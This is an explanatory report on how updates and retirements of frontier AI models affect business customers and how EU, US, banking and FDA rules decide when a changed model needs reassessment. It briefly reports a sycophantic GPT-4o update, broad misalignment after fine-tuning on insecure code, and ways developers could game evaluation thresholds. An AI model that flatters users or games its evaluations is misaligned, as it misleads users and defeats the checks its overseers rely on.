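The survey also didn't cover why companies changed models. Some may have accepted slightly worse answers for a lower price, and others may have had to switch before their old model was retired. In a survey by Zapier, 42% of respondents who had tried to change AI vendors reported a smooth transition, and 58% said it failed or took much more effort than expected. Zapier has an interest in this result because it sells software that makes such changes easier. Changing vendors is also a bigger job than changing models.

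Both surveys suggest that problems are common, but neither can show whether most changes go well. The finding about engineering effort is more worrying for a customer with 60 days' notice, because a company that needs more than a month of engineering will use over half the notice period before it starts a gradual switch.

### What a contract can secure

A supplier can rewrite a policy page at any time, so a customer that depends on a notice period should have it in the contract. Six months would have covered most of the work described above. Suppliers will probably still insist on an exception for emergencies, as OpenAI does and as Microsoft does in *Model retirements*. That seems fair, since nobody benefits from six more months of a model with a serious security hole. Outside emergencies, Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch and commits to a period when both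 the old model and its replacement are available, so customers have time to compare them.

Contracts can also commit the supplier to a fixed version until an agreed date. Abraham and Bucknall found that only five of the nine suppliers they studied document how customers can request a fixed snapshot, and only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias points to. These terms and documents do not guarantee how the model will behave. A bank with enough influence could add to its contract an agreed set of test cases and the right to leave without penalty if the model's score falls below a certain level. It would also need permission to run the tests, because many suppliers restrict benchmarking.

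Quick incident reports would have helped customers during the faults at Anthropic in August 2025. If a supplier has to tell the bank within days which models a fault affected and when, the bank can recheck the letters it drafted during the fault.

Exit rights let a departing customer take things such as its logs, stored prompts, test cases and training examples. They can also require the supplier to keep the service running during the move. They usually can't cover a fine-tuned version of a supplier's private model, because the customer would need the supplier's weights to run it. No contract can make the next model behave like the last one, so at best it gives the customer time, information and a way to leave.

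### Federal purchasing

The US government is a very large customer, and its rules on notice of changes are still unsettled. According to *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies in memo M-24-18 to require contractors to notify them before adding new AI features or components to a service. The agency also had to accept the addition.

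OMB has since replaced that memo with M-25-22, which applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 1 October 2025, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*. Purchasing teams must look for vendor lock-in and for data that would be hard to move. According to a summary at JD Supra, agencies must also keep the components needed to run and monitor an AI system available for as long as necessary. Read strictly, that requirement would be hard to meet with a supplier that can retire a model at 60 days' notice.

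But OMB's memos apply only to agencies. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* points out that the government would have to change its purchasing regulations to bind contractors. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a clause that would partly do this. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause includes duties on change management and performance, which would override a seller's own commercial terms.

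GSA published a revised version in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the clause's duties would pass down the supply chain to model developers that have no contract with the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes a concession: contractors would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, submitted its comments. Unless a clause of this kind takes effect, an agency that wants notice of a model change has to write that requirement into its own contract.

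### Customers with less leverage

If GSA has to bargain over such terms, a company with ten employees has little hope of changing them. It accepts the standard ones, because the supplier loses almost nothing if it leaves. A large bank, by contrast, can promise years of spending and tell the supplier which terms its regulators expect.

Small customers also often buy through a reseller, which can shorten their notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company popular with small firms, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model and removes the model from its control panel a week later. It may adjust these periods to match the schedules of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Two weeks might be enough for a shop that uses a model to tidy up product descriptions, since the owner can check the new model by reading a few dozen. A small clinic would need longer to recheck how the new model summarises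 patients' notes, and it probably has no engineer to do it.

### Staying on the old version

Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told VentureBeat that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model". This is often sensible for a product that works, because the staff know the model's mistakes and have tests and alarms for them.

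However, the old model can become more expensive to keep. On Bedrock, a model's developer can raise its price for at least the last three months before it is retired, and HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle* warns that AWS is unlikely to approve requests for more capacity in that period. Newer models may also be cheaper at launch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it charged 20% less than it had for the previous version.

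An old model can also become less safe without changing. Anthropic stops updating models once it classes them as legacy, while attackers keep learning how to get around the models' safety training. New filters can block some of those attacks, but they can't correct the model's own mistakes. Customers who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no retirement date to meet, but they have to notice and fix such problems themselves.

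Waiting also makes the eventual change bigger. A customer that skips two versions avoids two rounds of testing but later has to deal with all their changes at once, perhaps within 60 days. Customers of Claude Haiku 4.5 could now get 60 days' notice of its retirement at any time, because Anthropic's promise not to retire the model before 15 October 2026 has expired.

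## Which updates require a new assessment under AI laws

A law that requires a safety assessment before a model's release must also define when an updated model counts as new. If any change made it new, a developer would have to repeat the assessment even after repairing a server. But if a model were new only when its name changed, DeepSeek's first assessment of deepseek-chat would have covered every later model the company served under that name.

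### What applies in the EU, and when

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. The rules for models took effect first. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

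Many of the EU's rules for AI systems concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and medical devices. In 2026, the EU postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The bodies writing the standards missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

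Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) points out that high-risk systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier could therefore keep an old hiring tool outside the rules by not redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

### "Substantial modification" of a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, training data and human oversight. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

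A provider can therefore avoid some later assessments by planning for changes in the first one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the breadth of that first assessment a strategic choice. CERRE is a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the work. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what the definition means in practice.

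CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Suppose the personnel department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The department retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
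- The department lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

Customers of frontier AI face the last case most often. Whether it requires a new assessment depends on whether the vendor anticipated the replacement in its first one, so two identical updates could have different legal consequences.

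The definition also applies to one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a planned update from the vendor makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The sensitivity of a second vendor's ward alarm depends on those risk scores. The alarm may now work worse, although nobody has changed it and the first vendor's update was probably not a substantial modification.

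A company can also change a system's legal status without changing the software. If it uses a general chatbot's API to build a tool that ranks job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The legal status is less clear when staff use an ordinary office chatbot to compare a few CVs. The chatbot has no earlier conformity assessment to compare this use with, and CERRE warns that a low threshold for reclassifying systems could turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems.

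The bank's complaint tool is probably not high-risk, so the supplier could replace its model without triggering any of these rules. If the bank used the same model to judge whether people could repay a loan, the high-risk rules would apply.

### Changing another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

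Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Another company could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations on further training before crossing the line. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes the threshold for systemic risk:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

In this example, that is a sixth of the real limit, so a developer that keeps its training figures secret can make the rule stricter for companies that modify its model.

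A company whose changes exceed the threshold must document only those changes and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The Commission chose computing power because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but it is a poor guide to side effects. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. At 500 tokens each, those examples would total 3 million tokens. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, a company retraining the whole model would need about 3.3 trillion, roughly a million times as many, to reach a third of the original computing power.

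The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and expects more to do so later. Its guidelines are not binding and the threshold is only indicative, so it could still argue that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's risk. However, the Commission assures companies in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

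### When a developer changes its own model

The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines made this explicit. For the developer, the European Commission treats a model as the same one from the start of its large initial training run until the end of its life, however much further training it gets.

Product names therefore don't always show which versions the law counts as the same model. DeepSeek repeated the later stages of training for the V4-Flash it released in July 2026, so that version would count as the same model as its predecessor despite its much higher scores. V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, so it would presumably count as a new model, even though DeepSeek served it to customers who requested the old name.

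Developers' duties continue after release, which keeps this from being a large loophole. They must keep their documentation up to date and, for models with systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing the risk. These duties therefore depend less on whether a model is new than on whether its risk has changed.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this into specific steps. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show another adequate way of complying. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code calls for developers to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail.

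The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. The Code's examples include serious incidents, better evaluation methods, and material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. Before releasing a deliberate change of this kind, the developer must finish both the updated report and a full risk assessment. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still hold.

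Several time limits apply:

- For its most capable models, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.
- It must send each update within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. This delays the paperwork, not the assessment.
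- Evaluators should have enough time to do the work. For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate.

The exemption for similarly safe models is narrow. The new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of both general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. An update that makes a model much more capable would not qualify.

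Customers may see little of the Model Reports, because developers publish summaries only as far as that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. But companies that build products on a model can ask for its technical documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign the Code must keep this documentation current after material changes and normally supply it within 14 days.

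Enforcement has also been cautious. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expected to intensify them after August 2026.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion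 in damage.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report, so two developers could make the same change and only one would have to report it. But outsiders can read each developer's rule and check whether the developer follows it, which is harder with the Code's term "materially".

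New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it leaves developers much the same discretion over updates. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Congress has passed no equivalent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but that requirement alone does not settle whether an updated model needs a second approval. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could in principle restrain a series of updates as well as a new model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER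 Act sets no binding federal safety standards for an updated model to meet.

### A new prompt, more computing time and further training

Suppose a developer makes each of three changes to a model with systemic risk that it already sells:

| Change | One-third guideline | Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Not met, because no training takes place | New assessment only if it materially undermines the case for safety | Probably no new report |
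| More computing time per answer | Not met, because only training counts | Listed as a possible reason for a new assessment | Depends on the developer's published rule |
| Further training | Applies only if another company does the training | Listed as a possible reason for a new assessment | Depends on the same rule, but the likeliest to count |

From December 2027, any of these changes could also be a substantial modification if it affects a high-risk system. That depends less on the type of change than on whether the provider planned for it and whether the system still meets the requirements.

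The system prompt is part of the Model Report, so changing the prompt immediately makes the report inaccurate. But the Code requires a new assessment only if the new prompt materially undermines the case for safety. An instruction to give shorter answers wouldn't do that, but one that made a chatbot press a political claim on millions of users might, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code sets no threshold for how much manipulation would be enough. If the bank writes its own system prompt, the Code places no duty on the bank.

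Caputo warned that a law based on training compute would miss the kind of gain that comes from longer reasoning. The Code covers longer reasoning by naming it explicitly, but doesn't specify how large an increase is material. If the developer's earlier tests already gave the model as much reasoning time as the update allows, the old assessment should still hold.

The Code would not have required a new assessment when OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026. Users with hard problems probably got worse answers, but the change did not make the model more dangerous. The Code is meant to protect the public from systemic risks, not to ensure that customers are told when a product gets worse.

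Further training is a harder problem, because a duty that depends on what the developer has reason to believe can easily fail to cover a change that nobody tests for. If the Code had applied in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the company would have had to ask whether the update materially changed the model's behaviour in a way that affected systemic risk. It would probably have answered no, because its evaluations had not detected the sycophancy.

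### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms such as "material change" with re-evaluation triggers, which are defined events or thresholds after which somebody must assess a system again, and with lighter duties for smaller changes. Their proposal has three parts:

- **Capability:** the developer must carry out a full new evaluation if an update moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly changes how often the model refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests, or adds a dangerous ability it lacked before.
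- **Drift:** the developer must update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. For example, the model may follow a required format less often.
- **Components:** the developer must record in a log, within a fixed time, any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools or computing time per answer.

Under this scheme, developers would always have to log a new system prompt or an increase in computing time, but the change would require a full evaluation only if it altered the model's abilities or refusals enough. It is less clear how the scheme would treat further training, because the list of components doesn't include the weights. A retrained model that stayed within both sets of thresholds might require no disclosure at all. Lawmakers could fix this by adding weights to the list.

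Abraham and Bucknall don't specify which thresholds to use, and any threshold gives developers an incentive to game it. A developer could train its model to score steadily on the official tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest replacing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but they don't expect this to remove the problem.

Developers can also unintentionally make changes that official tests miss. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code did well on the standard questions and misbehaved mainly when told to format its answers like code. An official test without that instruction could have missed the change.

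Developers could also divide a large change into small ones. If the threshold is five percentage points and each version is compared with the one before, six updates of one point each would never exceed it. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would catch the sixth update. Vague wording such as "materially" is harder to evade this way, but it leaves the developer to decide whether its own update needs a new assessment.

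The other main objection is that reassessment delays repairs. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Waiting 20 business days for an evaluation would have left users with the faulty model for another four weeks. A developer that made one material update a month would need 240 business days of evaluation a year, or nearly every working day. Its evaluators could test one update while engineers prepared the next, but each update would still reach users about four weeks late.

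The Code avoids some of this, because a repair that only makes the model safer shouldn't weaken the case that it is safe. But the Code has no separate exception for urgent repairs, and a developer may not know in the first few hours whether a repair has side effects. The capability trigger could be worse, because a new filter that blocks a jailbreak is meant to change how often the system refuses unsafe requests, so a successful repair could require a full evaluation.

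Both problems are smaller with the component log, because developers can't avoid it by gaming a benchmark and can release a repair before recording it. During Anthropic's faults of August 2025, a dated entry for the server change would also have given customers somewhere to start looking for the cause. Entries could leave out details that help attackers, such as exactly what a filter blocks.

A log doesn't show whether a change was safe, so the law would still need to specify which changes require a full evaluation. The law could let developers release urgent repairs immediately and evaluate them within a few weeks, but it would have to define "urgent", or developers could use the exception for ordinary updates too. It could also exempt a return to a version that had already passed, unless developers had replaced that version to fix a security flaw.

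## How bank and medical-device regulators handle a supplier's model change

AI laws place most of their duties on developers. Banks and medical-device makers also answer to their own regulators, which had rules for models or software long before chatbots existed. US bank regulators generally let a bank start using a model without their approval, then send examiners to check how the bank manages it. The FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Both kinds of regulator hold the bank or device maker responsible for a problem even if an AI supplier's change caused it.

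### Validation and monitoring at US banks

Banks have long used models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the 2011 guidance on these models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance, which covers testing, validation, monitoring and products bought from vendors.

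Suppose a model estimates that 3% of a group of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. Before using it, the bank checks its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense for the job. For example, the bank checks whether the model learned from similar borrowers. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its estimates with actual defaults, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. If 500 borrowers default instead of the expected 300, either the model was wrong or the economy has changed since it was built, and the bank has to find out which. The bank can make this comparison without seeing inside the model, so it can also do so for a vendor's product.

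Checking a model's outputs against later events works less well for frontier AI. A bank can compare credit scores with later defaults, but no later event shows whether a letter to an upset customer was right. Where there is such an event, it may come too late. If a bank had started using the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 to help judge loans on 29 September 2025, the date in its name, the first full year of results would have been ready on 29 September 2026. Anthropic gave notice the next day that it would retire the snapshot, which would have left the bank another 61 days to use it.

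The April guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving", although rapid change also makes retesting important. So the guidance covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to judge loans, but not a language model doing the same job. The regulators said they would soon ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

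The omission matters less because the guidance is not binding. The OCC says supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The title is misleading because the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites a recent executive order. The term could therefore cover a ten-year-old fraud detector, whereas most people who write about superintelligence mean AI far more capable than any human. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, though, since the April guidance covers the rest.

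It has sixteen components, including vendors, performance monitoring and testing. The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit, as sources of evidence that a bank's controls still work. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises several points that bear on a supplier's update:

- A bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after a material change.
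- How often it validates a system, and how independently, may depend on the system's rate of change and on whether it relies on "third-party or continuously updated models".
- Monitoring may look for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.
- A bank may reconsider privacy when the model or its provider changes.

The OCC told examiners that its supervisory framework sets no expectations for banks. Banks don't have to use it to assess themselves either, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

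An examiner could ask the bank that moved its complaint tool from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 whether it treated the new model as a material change, what it retested, and how it would notice a rare fault. The examiner would probably not press hard, because the OCC bases risk on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. In one of its examples, a simple program allowed to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

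Rating a model's risk by how the bank uses it is a sensible way to set priorities, but the rating doesn't track changes to the model itself. If the bank lets the tool issue refunds by itself, the rating should rise even though the model is the same. But the rating stays the same if the supplier replaces the model and staff still check every draft, although the drafts may be worse. A bank can use the rating to decide how much retesting an update deserves, but not to detect that an update has happened.

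### Whether examiners need new rules

*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) accepts that federal guidance stopped short of rules, but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. This argument has considerable merit. Existing laws on lending and privacy apply whatever technology a bank uses. Regulators have had joint guidance on outside suppliers since 2023, and comparing a system's results with expected results doesn't require understanding its weights. A bank that ran its old complaints through the old and new models, tried the new one on a few cases first and kept the ability to switch back would be following ordinary good practice in model risk.

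American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance. It agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models had slowed careful adoption and that regulators were right to stop, but argues that putting nothing in its place is risky. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI, because they have to judge whether the bank is safe and sound. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, so banks may doubt a regulator's statement that a document is optional.

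The two sides agree that examiners can ask the right questions but disagree over whether a bank can know beforehand what counts as a good answer. The November framework helps with the questions, and the OCC plans to update it regularly. But if one bank retested a new model on 500 cases and another retested the same model on 5,000, an examiner would find no figure in the points above for deciding whether 500 was enough. A large bank can work that out for itself, while a small one is more likely to depend on its vendor.

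### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A device manufacturer normally has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that wants to keep improving its software could therefore have to file many submissions. To avoid this, the FDA lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission, describing the changes they intend to make. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

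The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including any retraining and the performance each new version must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

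UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, has an approved plan for changes. A clinician sets up the patient's insulin treatment, and the patient reports blood glucose, meals, doses and symptoms by text or voice. The app works out the next dose from the clinician's instructions. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says the plan has six categories of change but lists only five: default values, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data.

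The plan suits changes such as adding a newly approved insulin, which UpDoc can handle much as a payroll company handles a new tax rate. UpDoc knows what it will add and can calculate the correct doses for a set of test patients before it edits the program. It must also rerun its regression tests and pass every one. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. The dosing calculation must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

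None of the categories covers replacing a language model. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed algorithm to set the dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. This keeps the model from inventing a dose, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the model still has to extract the right facts from what the patient says.

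Suppose a patient says, "It was 180 yesterday but 95 this morning." The old model records 95 as the morning reading, which is within a typical target range of 80 to 130. After the supplier updates the model, it records 180. The dosing algorithm could then raise the patient's insulin when no change was needed, even though the dosing code would be working as the FDA cleared it. UpDoc's safeguards would limit the harm, because by default it won't change a dose by more than 20% at a time, and it can average several readings. A missed symptom might be worse, because the app is supposed to stop and tell the patient to get medical help when certain symptoms come up.

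### Why a supplier's update fits the plan badly

A device maker could try to include a new language model in its plan. The testing would be the easier part to write. The protocol might require the new model to extract every reading, dose and symptom correctly from 3,000 varied conversations. If the model passed, the maker could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it makes errors in no more than about 1 in 1,000 conversations of that kind.

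The other parts need information the manufacturer doesn't have. It can't describe how a model its supplier hasn't built yet will differ from the current one, and it can say little about the risks, because further training can have side effects that even the supplier may miss. The supplier also decides how to retrain the model and when to release it. If the device uses an alias, the new model may reach patients before the manufacturer has tested it.

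Naming a snapshot prevents that surprise, but the supplier will eventually retire it. The device maker then has to decide whether the replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, in which case the device needs a new clearance. The clearance letter, FDA (2025), warns that failing to apply when required would make the device adulterated and misbranded under the law.

A supplier could retire a model before the FDA clears its replacement. The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device 85 days later, on 23 December. If a supplier gave 60 days' notice and the manufacturer applied that same day, a review of the same length would end 25 days after the old model was retired. In practice the gap would be longer, because the manufacturer would need to test the replacement before applying. A longer notice period in the contract would help, as would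 running an open-weight model on the manufacturer's own servers, where nobody else can retire it.

### Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

Accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports UpDoc's June 2026 announcement that the FDA had cleared what the company describes as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. But after the FDA's August discussion paper, a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI device yet.

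Both statements are understandable given the FDA's records on UpDoc, which describe a drug-dose calculator with a "Conversation Service" that collects data by voice or chat, and never mention a language model. The agency may see the conversation as a way of entering data into a conventional device, although the spokesperson didn't explain this. At the time of the announcement, Innolitics wasn't sure whether UpDoc was talking about the device cleared in December or a newer one. By August the firm was citing the December clearance as proof that a narrow, supervised use of a language model could be cleared.

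Most likely, the FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model, but not one whose language model makes the medical decision. Innolitics notes that the clearance records don't list the foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath a product), its version or the prompts. News coverage from 2024 named GPT-4 and Google's MedLM among the models UpDoc used. A doctor can't tell from the clearance documents which models the FDA reviewed, or whether the app still uses them.

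### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, which works when the inputs are bounded and the outputs fixed. For generative devices, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to the paper, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors are examined, since they qualify without being tested on every possible case. A device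 would first undergo a range of benchmark tests, which could include repeated runs, reworded questions, and checks on whether it recognises an emergency. It would then have to be shown to work in clinical conditions, which might mean running it on real patients' information without showing their doctors the results or, for some devices, a full clinical trial.

The FDA would test the final device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. This is the right way to handle updates because the test would catch faults in a prompt or filter as well as in the model. It also means the supplier's test results can't replace the manufacturer's. The drawback is that every supplier update changes the final device, so someone has to decide each time how much of the test to repeat.

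Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA is also open to benchmarks shared by many manufacturers, which would let reviewers compare devices. But the paper warns that public benchmarks can leak into training data.

### More monitoring after approval

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might then repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in the results.

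Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through the FDA, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before approval covers one version of a model, frozen months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Cheaper approvals would be good for Innolitics's business, but its point about frozen versions is hard to dispute.

Monitoring can be slow, though. If clinicians review 100 conversations a week, they need 30 weeks to get through 3,000, and the supplier may change the model again before they finish. Repeating the benchmarks on the day of each change would be a much faster way to find the faults they cover.

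Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but has found that they don't always do so.

### Question 24 and the confidential file

In Question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' foundation models that may affect a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. The FDA has also not settled what would happen once a manufacturer found a change. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality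 records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

That second option assumes that the manufacturer can hold the change back. A manufacturer using a snapshot can do so until the snapshot's retirement date. But when the change comes through an alias or a fault in the supplier's servers, it reaches patients before it can be authorised.

In October 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA rerunning a fixed test every night to detect when a cloud supplier had changed its model without notice. Such tests could miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests.

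The FDA's other idea is to let a model developer voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about its model, which device makers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to the way a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company that uses them. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and the developer's "update notification commitments". Filing it would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any use, so each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe.

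The commitments would be the most useful part for a device maker. A supplier might be more reluctant to break a promise of six months' notice if it had made that promise to the FDA rather than only on a web page. But the rest of the file would go out of date with each new version unless the developer updated it. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose anything. Medical devices are probably a small part of their sales, and many will see no reason to accept extra duties for them. Innolitics hopes that some will accept these duties to attract healthcare customers.

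RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 public comments with competing advice. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber's members include both device makers and the companies that supply their models. These groups have different interests in Question 24, because early notice of every update would make the device makers' work easier and the suppliers' work harder.

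Covington expects that companies may wait months or years for formal guidance. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in April 2019 and its final guidance on change plans in December 2024, five years and eight months later. At that pace, guidance on generative AI would arrive in the spring of 2032. Decisions on individual devices may settle some questions sooner, as they did when the FDA approved the first change plans in 2020.
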